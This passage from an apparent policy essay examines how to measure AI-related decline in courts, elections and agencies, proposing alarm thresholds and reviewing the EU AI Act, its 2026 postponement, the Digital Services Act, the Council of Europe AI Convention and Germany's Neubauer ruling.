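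The world average has fallen back to its 1995 level when countries are weighted equally, and to its 1978 level when they are weighted by population. Individual countries can change much faster. The American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. During 2025, the score for Congress's checks on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for the courts' checks fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

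V-Dem also uses two thresholds, similar to the floor and the earlier alarm in the court example. It considers a country to have entered an episode of change once its electoral democracy score has moved by 0.1, and puts it on a watchlist at 0.075. But the scores would make a poor legal trigger. V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year, so a revision alone could move a country across the line. Experts also re-score elections only in election years, so the American election scores for 2025 describe the 2024 election and could not have been changed by anything that happened in 2025.

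*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) raises a more basic doubt, because it found little evidence of decline in facts that require little expert judgement. Its data mostly end around 2020. Ruling parties had been losing elections at much the same rate since the late 1990s. Constitutional limits on leaders had stayed constant or grown slightly. More journalists were in jail than in the early 2000s, but fewer were being killed.

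Little and Meng suggest that experts may have become harsher. V-Dem usually has five to ten experts for each rating and adjusts for some being stricter than others, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. If years of alarming news made all of them stricter, the scores would fall even if nothing else changed. Little and Meng accept that leaders may instead have switched to subtler methods, which the facts they use don't capture. They still think that those who claim a global decline should have to prove it.

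*Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) disputes both the argument and the data behind it. The paper points out that every measure must balance how much of democracy it covers against how much room it leaves for bias. The team includes V-Dem's founding director, so they are defending their own work, but Hungary suggests that they are right about coverage. A measure of whether ruling parties lose elections would count the defeat of Fidesz in 2026 as a sign of health, but would miss what the party had done to the courts during its 16 years in office.

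A third study, *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), falls between the other two. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable facts to predict the scores in three well-known indices. They found some backsliding, but it started later and was smaller than some of the indices suggest. Two of the four researchers also worked on the reply to Little and Meng, which makes this partial concession more convincing.

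The dispute over democratic backsliding is mostly about the world average. In their closing article, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) write that everyone involved agrees backsliding is happening in at least some countries. A threshold for one court doesn't depend on the world average, and a country's score would hardly move if a single benefits tribunal stopped correcting mistakes. A guide from Democratic Erosion (2025) recommends records of individual events for this kind of local detail. These records are hard to combine into comparisons between countries, but a threshold for a single tribunal doesn't need such comparisons.

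The V-Dem data also give some reason for hope, since Nord and colleagues report that about 70% of recent episodes of autocratisation were later reversed. But a country can change direction without fully recovering. Poland elected a new government in 2023, and two years later its score was still below its 2015 level.

### Finding out whether AI was the cause

These scores don't show why an institution declined. Nord and colleagues attribute the fall in the American legislature's score to Congress giving up its powers to the president. A political change that large would make any effect of AI in the same year very hard to detect.

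Courts could make AI's effect easier to see by introducing it in stages. Suppose half of a country's courts adopt a system two years before the rest. The share of wrong decisions corrected on appeal falls from 60% to 45% in the courts that adopted it early, and from 60% to 55% in the others. The system then probably accounts for about 10 points of the 15-point drop. This comparison would miss any harm that affects all the courts equally, such as a flood of filings written with chatbots.

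Setting a minimum level of function works even when the cause of a decline is unknown. A court down to 905 adjudicators needs to train more, whether the others left because of software, low pay or a minister's threats. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy, because limits on AI would not help a court whose judges are leaving for better salaries.

### Indicators for courts, elections and agencies

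The alarm levels in the table are untested proposals, and a country would have to adjust them after measuring its own starting point.

| Institution | What to measure | Proposed alarm | How the figure could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Courts | Adjudicators who can decide a set of test cases without AI | The level given by the staffing formula | Test cases may be easier than real ones |
| Courts | Share of planted errors that survive an appeal | Clearly higher than before AI arrived | Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors |
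| Elections | Share of the losing side's voters who think officials counted correctly | 10 points below the average of the last three elections | Party leaders can lower it with false claims |
| Elections | Share of senior local officials who have left since the last election | One in four | Many may reach retirement age together |
| Agencies | Time from the first successful appeal against a practice to its correction for everyone affected | Six months | The agency can settle cases before anyone rules on them |
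| Agencies | Share of urgent decisions that staff can make on time with the system off | 90% | Staff can prepare for an announced test |

Robodebt would have triggered the fifth indicator in September 2017, six months after Terry Carney's first ruling and more than two years before the government conceded. For the fourth indicator, Nord and colleagues report that 40% of American election officials have left since the 2020 election. That figure covers more than one election cycle, so it isn't directly comparable with the proposed alarm, but it would justify a closer look.

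Chance will cause some false alarms. If an auditor plants 200 errors a year and on average 10% survive, each year's result will usually be between 6% and 14%, so a rise from 10% to 12% is not a reason to switch anything off. A small court would have to combine several years of results, so it would notice a real decline later.

People can also manipulate a target. Peterson cites research on public management in which officials met the target while defeating its purpose. A ministry could keep 905 people on the payroll as adjudicators and have them do nothing but sign drafts, which is why the first indicator counts only those who pass a test. A government that prefers weak courts could also let the number fall to 906 and correctly say it had obeyed the law. The floor should therefore come with a limit on how fast the number can fall, so that a steady decline leads to questions long before it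 reaches the alarm level.

### Who sets the threshold and who enforces it

A court that measures its own decline has reasons both to understate and to overstate it. A chief justice who likes the new software may not want to report that her judges can no longer work without it, but she may exaggerate the problem if she wants a bigger budget. A minister who bought the system has a reason to report that there is no problem.

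One solution is for the legislature to set the alarm level before the court adopts the system, when nobody yet knows whom a bad result would embarrass. An independent auditor could measure the result each year and publish the underlying data so that outsiders can check it. If the result fell below the alarm level, recruitment would automatically start and further automation would stop unless the legislature voted otherwise, so the burden of proof would be on those who wanted to continue automating.

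Malta's committee for assessing candidates for judicial office is a partial model for a body that measures the courts. In the Maltese case, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that such a committee must be sufficiently independent of the legislature, the executive and the authority it advises. Politicians may not sit on Malta's committee, whose members include the auditor general and the ombudsman. If the prime minister rejects its advice, the government must publish the reasons within five days. A government that wanted to override an alarm could have the same duty. However, the chief justice chairs the Maltese committee and would be the wrong person to chair a body that measures the courts.

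Someone also has to be able to sue if the government ignores the alarm. This is hard because a slow decline rarely gives any one person a strong claim. Repubblika didn't claim a violation of its own rights under EU law, so it couldn't rely directly on the EU's guarantee of a fair hearing. It could sue only because Maltese law allows such lawsuits in the public interest. The Court instead applied the rule that member states must provide effective legal protection. Countries that don't allow public-interest lawsuits of this kind would need to allow them for enforcing thresholds.

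Even then, litigation is slow. The Maltese case took almost two years, and the Court refused to speed it up because the issues were sensitive and complex. In that time, the court in the example would shrink from 1,000 adjudicators to about 903. While the case was pending, Malta amended its constitution in July 2020, following advice the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts at the Council of Europe, had given in December 2018. The lawsuit may have added to the pressure, but the sequence suggests that outside experts with no power to compel anyone can sometimes get results before a court does, if the government is willing to listen.

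Waiting for complaints would be even slower. Peterson mentions a distinction between "police patrol" oversight, where inspectors look for problems, and "fire alarm" oversight, where other people report them. Fire alarm oversight suits sudden harms. But a woman whose appeal gets a ten-minute review rarely knows that reviewers used to spend an hour, so she has nothing to report. Catching gradual loss therefore requires police patrol oversight, which here is the auditor's yearly test.

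Small abuses are hard to rally people against, partly because no single date stands out. A threshold supplies one. If the law requires training to start when the number of adjudicators falls to 905, and the auditor reports 903, the opposition can ask the minister that week why training hasn't started. A government that has captured the auditor and the judges can still ignore the threshold.

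## What existing law protects and what it leaves out

A minister who lets a court shrink below its alarm level breaks the law only if that level is written into law, and no major AI law includes one yet. Several laws protect courts and elections in other ways. They differ in whether they cover the combined effect of many AI systems or only one system at a time, whether they set a threshold, and whether they protect future generations.

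### Software for courts and campaigns under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts heavy duties on uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk. One class covers justice and democratic processes, including systems meant to help judges in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" or in applying the law to a case, and systems meant for "influencing the outcome of an election or referendum". Recital 61, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, says these systems are high-risk because they could affect democracy, the rule of law and the right to a fair trial, and it names bias, errors and opacity as the risks. It also says that a human must still make the final decision, but a recital only explains the law and creates no duty.

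Suppliers of high-risk AI systems must manage the risks, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. A court must assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and must assign trained people to oversee it. Someone affected by the resulting decision can ask what part the system played. These protections help people contest decisions.

A system is exempt from most of these duties if it does only a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. The European Commission's guidance page *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, on its AI Act Service Desk, gives examples of what is covered.

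| | High-risk | Exempt or outside the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Courts | Drafting judgments, including small-claims decisions; suggesting how precedents apply to the facts | Sorting claims by type; searching case law and summarising the results; building a chronology from the evidence; checking a finished draft for factual points it missed; assigning cases by workload |
| Elections | Targeting political advertisements; chatbots that campaign for a candidate; recommending a party to a voter | Writing slogans for a campaign to review; predicting who will donate; counting ballots mechanically; telling voters where and when to vote |

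The guidance classifies a product as a whole. Software that extracts facts, finds similar cases and suggests text for the ruling is therefore high-risk, even though a tool that only extracted facts could be exempt.

Separate products get no such treatment. Suppose a court buys five tools from five suppliers. One sorts incoming claims, one searches and summarises case law, one builds chronologies, one checks draft rulings for gaps and one polishes their style. Under the guidance, each could be exempt or fall outside the class. Together they would influence what the judge reads, the order she reads it in and what she thinks of her own draft. The Act would not require anyone to check whether she can still spot a mistake without them. This example illustrates the accumulation argument's premise about combined effects.

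The line between judging and administration is also less clear than the guidance makes it look. Assigning cases by workload counts as administration, but a government that wants friendly rulings cares which judge hears each case. After 2011, the head of Hungary's new judicial office could move cases between courts, a power the country gave up in 2013 after criticism from the Venice Commission. Whoever sets the criteria for case-assignment software could also steer cases to particular judges, although software that only balances workloads does not do this.

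Under the EU AI Act, whether a system counts as high-risk for elections depends on what it is meant to do. This category covers a campaign's persuasion chatbot but not an ordinary assistant that leans slightly towards one party, because nobody intended the assistant to influence votes. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people, so the Act would probably not have applied to Australia's Robodebt scheme.

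### The delay until December 2027

The high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this class. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards, national authorities that were not ready, and the much higher cost of compliance under the old date. Because the duties had never applied, the principle of non-regression would probably not forbid the delay.

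Systems already in use before the new date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A justice ministry that installs a drafting system in November 2027 could have 33 months before the duties apply to it. A court that loses 5% of its adjudicators a year would lose about 13% in that time.

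Two smaller changes affect staff skills and public scrutiny. The Act used to require suppliers and users of AI to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee any particular level. A supplier that considers its system exempt must still register it, but no longer has to include a summary of its reasons. Authorities can demand the full assessment, so this change affects them little, but a lawyer who wants to know why her local court's new software counts as exempt may no longer find the reasons in the register.

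### Large models and large platforms

Another part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole that can spread widely through products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

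This is a genuine threshold, but it measures the effort that went into a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, or 7% of the threshold. The persuasion experiments showed that extra training can make a small model about as persuasive as a much larger one, so a model far below the threshold could still be very useful to a dishonest campaign. The Commission can also designate smaller models, but it would first have to know about them.

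A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 names four risks that developers who sign it must always examine: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Manipulation is relevant to elections, but none of the four risks covers a tribunal that can no longer keep up with the filings it receives.

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law, comes closer to covering an ordinary AI assistant with a slight political lean. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks every year, including negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". They must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. In December 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks, shortly after Romania's Constitutional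 Court annulled the first round of a presidential election.

Intent doesn't matter under this law, so an assistant's lean could count as a risk if the assistant is part of a large platform or search engine. For these assistants, the Omnibus also makes the platform's own risk assessment the starting point for supervision under the AI Act.

Each company still examines only its own service. European regulators publish a yearly overview of the risks that recur across platforms. This is probably the closest EU law comes to examining the platforms' combined effect, but the overview relies heavily on what the companies report. Under the Omnibus, officials may use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This protects companies from having to incriminate themselves twice, but it will make it harder to connect what different officials have found.

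### A treaty that names democratic institutions

The Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature, has the most relevant wording. Article 5 requires governments to take measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine the "integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions and processes". It mentions the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. The word "effectiveness" is important because an honest and independent court can still be too overloaded to correct mistakes.

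It is less clear whether Article 5 covers unintended harm. A court that buys software to clear its backlog, for example, is not using it to undermine institutions. The equally authoritative French version uses the phrase *pour porter atteinte* ("to undermine"), and *pour* suggests a purpose. Article 16 fills part of this gap. It requires governments to identify and reduce risks by considering "actual and potential impacts" on democracy and the rule of law, regardless of intent, and to keep monitoring them. If a government considers some use of AI incompatible with the functioning of democracy, it must assess whether a moratorium or ban is needed.

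Where AI could significantly affect human rights, the Convention also requires that people get enough information to contest decisions that the AI made or substantially informed. A Council of Europe handbook, *Relevant human rights and principles*, adds that states may place proportionate limits on paid political advertisements that risk giving powerful groups an unfair advantage.

The treaty has large exceptions. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect democratic institutions. A government could easily present a facial recognition system like Moscow's as a security measure.

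More importantly, the treaty has no legal force yet. The Dutch government's Treaty Database page, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified the treaty. According to the Council of Europe, five signatories must ratify, including at least three of its member states. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them member states. If they did so in mid-November 2026, the Convention would enter into force on 1 March 2027.

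Even then, the Convention might change little inside the EU. When the EU ratified it in May 2026, it declared that it would apply the Convention to private companies through the AI Act. Two months later, the EU postponed the part of that Act that deals with courts and elections.

### Rules that courts write for themselves

Courts have mostly made their own rules about AI, which makes it harder for a justice ministry to influence judges through their software.

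UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines on using AI in courts and tribunals in December 2025. They set out fifteen principles, including human oversight, accuracy and auditability, but are not binding. They meet a need, since in an earlier UNESCO survey of people working in justice systems, 44% had used AI tools for their work but only 9% said their organisation had provided guidelines or training.

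The US federal judiciary circulated interim guidance on 31 July 2025, the same month that Judges Neals and Wingate withdrew their orders. It allowed judges and staff to use and experiment with AI, but warned them against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. Users had to check the tools' output and remained accountable for it. The guidance also encouraged each court to adopt a local policy.

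In a practice notice of December 2023, Canada's Federal Court promised not to use AI in making its judgments and orders without first consulting the public. Most court guidance covers how an individual judge should handle a particular document, but this promise covers a change to the court itself and gives lawyers and citizens a chance to object before it happens. The promise is fragile because the court can replace the notice. It also does not cover research tools that gradually do more of a judge's reading.

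None of these rules requires a court to test whether its judges can still work without AI.

### Later generations in declarations and constitutions

On 22 September 2024, the 193 member states of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. It is the clearest official statement about later generations, but it is among the weakest in law because no citizen can sue a government for breaking it. *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, by Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, describes the declaration's aim as ensuring that systems of governance act in solidarity with future generations. Member states adopted it together with a Global Digital Compact, which covers AI, but according to the paper, nobody has yet tried to reconcile the two texts.

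National provisions can be stronger. According to Yusuf and colleagues, nearly half of all written constitutions address the long-term well-being of people not yet born, and Wales has a commissioner who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions and reviews what they do. But governments can also weaken such offices. Hungary established a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2007, and the constitution that Orbán's government introduced in 2012 reduced the office to a deputy post under the general ombudsman, with weaker powers.

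In March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went much further in a case known as *Neubauer*, after one of the young people who brought it. A 2019 law required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from their 1990 level by 2030, but did not say clearly enough what would happen afterwards. The court's reasoning had several steps:

1. The constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, with responsibility towards future generations. The court took this to require climate neutrality eventually.
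2. Germany can therefore emit only a limited further amount of carbon dioxide.
3. The 2019 law allowed people to use up most of that amount by 2030.
4. Almost everything people do still causes emissions, so the state would later have to restrict their freedom very severely.
5. Those later restrictions were already built into the present law, which meant that young people could challenge it now.

The court ordered parliament to set out the path after 2030 in more detail. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and brought the date for climate neutrality forward to 2045.

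The same reasoning could apply to a court system running out of judges. Germany's constitution guarantees access to the courts against acts of public authority. Suppose a law let the number of trained judges fall so low that restoring it would take more than five years. A 20-year-old could argue that the law already makes it certain that she will at some point have no effective appeal, and that by the time she needs one, it will be too late to sue.

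The comparison has weak points. The constitutional duty towards future generations covers nature and animals but doesn't mention institutions. Scientists can estimate a remaining carbon budget, but there is no agreed minimum number of judges a country needs. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, whereas a country can train new judges. The young people in *Neubauer* succeeded by relying on their own rights. The court said that people not yet born have no individual rights under the constitution, so a similar lawsuit would cover only the first few decades of the period democratic trusteeship is meant to protect.

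An earlier ruling by the same court may be a better precedent. In a 2011 case about loans to Greece and other euro countries, it held that parliament would violate citizens' right to vote if it gave up control of the budget in a way that left future parliaments unable to decide on it. That is very close to Thompson's principle and does not concern nature. Handing judging to a machine that parliament could no longer replace might fail the same test. Slow decline would probably pass, because parliament never gives anything up in a single act that someone could challenge.

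Only the climate ruling covers all three points:

| Instrument | Combined effect of many systems or sources | Threshold | Later generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Only within one product | None for institutions | No specific duty |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | One model, wherever people use it | 10^25 training operations | No specific duty |
| Digital Services Act | One service at a time, plus a yearly overview | 45 million users, which decides who has duties | No specific duty |
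| Framework Convention | Possibly, through risk monitoring | None | No specific duty |
| Court guidance | No | None, though Canada's court promised consultation | No |
| UN Declaration | Not specific to AI | None | Yes, without legal force |
| *Neubauer* | Yes, for emissions | The remaining carbon budget | Yes, mainly through young people alive today |

### Borrowing from environmental law

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues credit the AI Act and the Convention with advances in record-keeping and transparency, but still see a gap in how the two address combined effects.

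The Belgian legal scholar Nathalie Smuha had proposed a way to fill this gap in 2021. She distinguishes harm to individuals and groups from societal harm, which damages an interest that everyone shares, such as the rule of law. Someone who has suffered no particular loss usually can't sue over societal harm. Environmental law faced the same problem with polluted rivers, and Smuha suggests borrowing three of its solutions:

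- Impact assessments would be mandatory, and the public could comment on them.
- Public bodies would monitor AI's effects on society and publish what they find.
- People would have rights to information, to participation and to go to court without having to prove that they had suffered harm themselves.

Smuha's second proposal would provide the data that an auditor needs. The third would let associations like Malta's Repubblika sue in countries that don't currently allow public-interest lawsuits. The proposals don't set a threshold at which anyone has to act, but environmental law has a tool for that too.

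EU law controls air pollution in two ways. Each new car has to meet an emission standard, and the air in any place may exceed a set level of fine dust on no more than 35 days a year, wherever the dust comes from. The air on a street full of cars can exceed the dust limit even if every car meets its emission standard. In 2008 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Dieter Janecek, who lived on a busy road in Munich, could require the authorities to draw up an action plan when there was a risk of exceeding the limit.

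The AI Act regulates individual tools, much as the emissions standard regulates individual cars, but AI law has no equivalent of the pollution limit for the street. An equivalent rule would set a minimum for what a court must still be able to do, whichever tools its judges use and whoever supplied them. Measurements of a judge's skill would be less exact than measurements of dust, but a person in Janecek's position would not have to prove which of the five tools had caused the problem.

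A serious objection is that such rules would slow down useful public services. In the United States, full environmental impact statements took four and a half years on average during the 2010s, and opponents have sued over them to fight railways and wind farms as well as pipelines. In Pakistan, where JudgeGPT helped courts resolve more cases, a delay that long would leave many more people waiting for a ruling. The right to sue that Smuha proposes could also attract people with other motives. For example, a landlords' association might claim to be defending the rule of law when it sues to block software that helps tribunals decide tenants' appeals sooner.

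The Omnibus came from the same worry about cost, and dismissing that worry would be unwise. Deadlines for assessments and lawsuits would help, as would a rule that a lawsuit does not suspend the service unless a judge finds a risk of irreversible damage. There could also be fewer rules for individual tools if regulators followed the European air rules, under which nobody needs permission to drive to work as long as the street stays under its pollution limit. In the same way, a court well above its floor could try new drafting software with little paperwork, and only a court close to its floor would first have to show that the software would not push it below.
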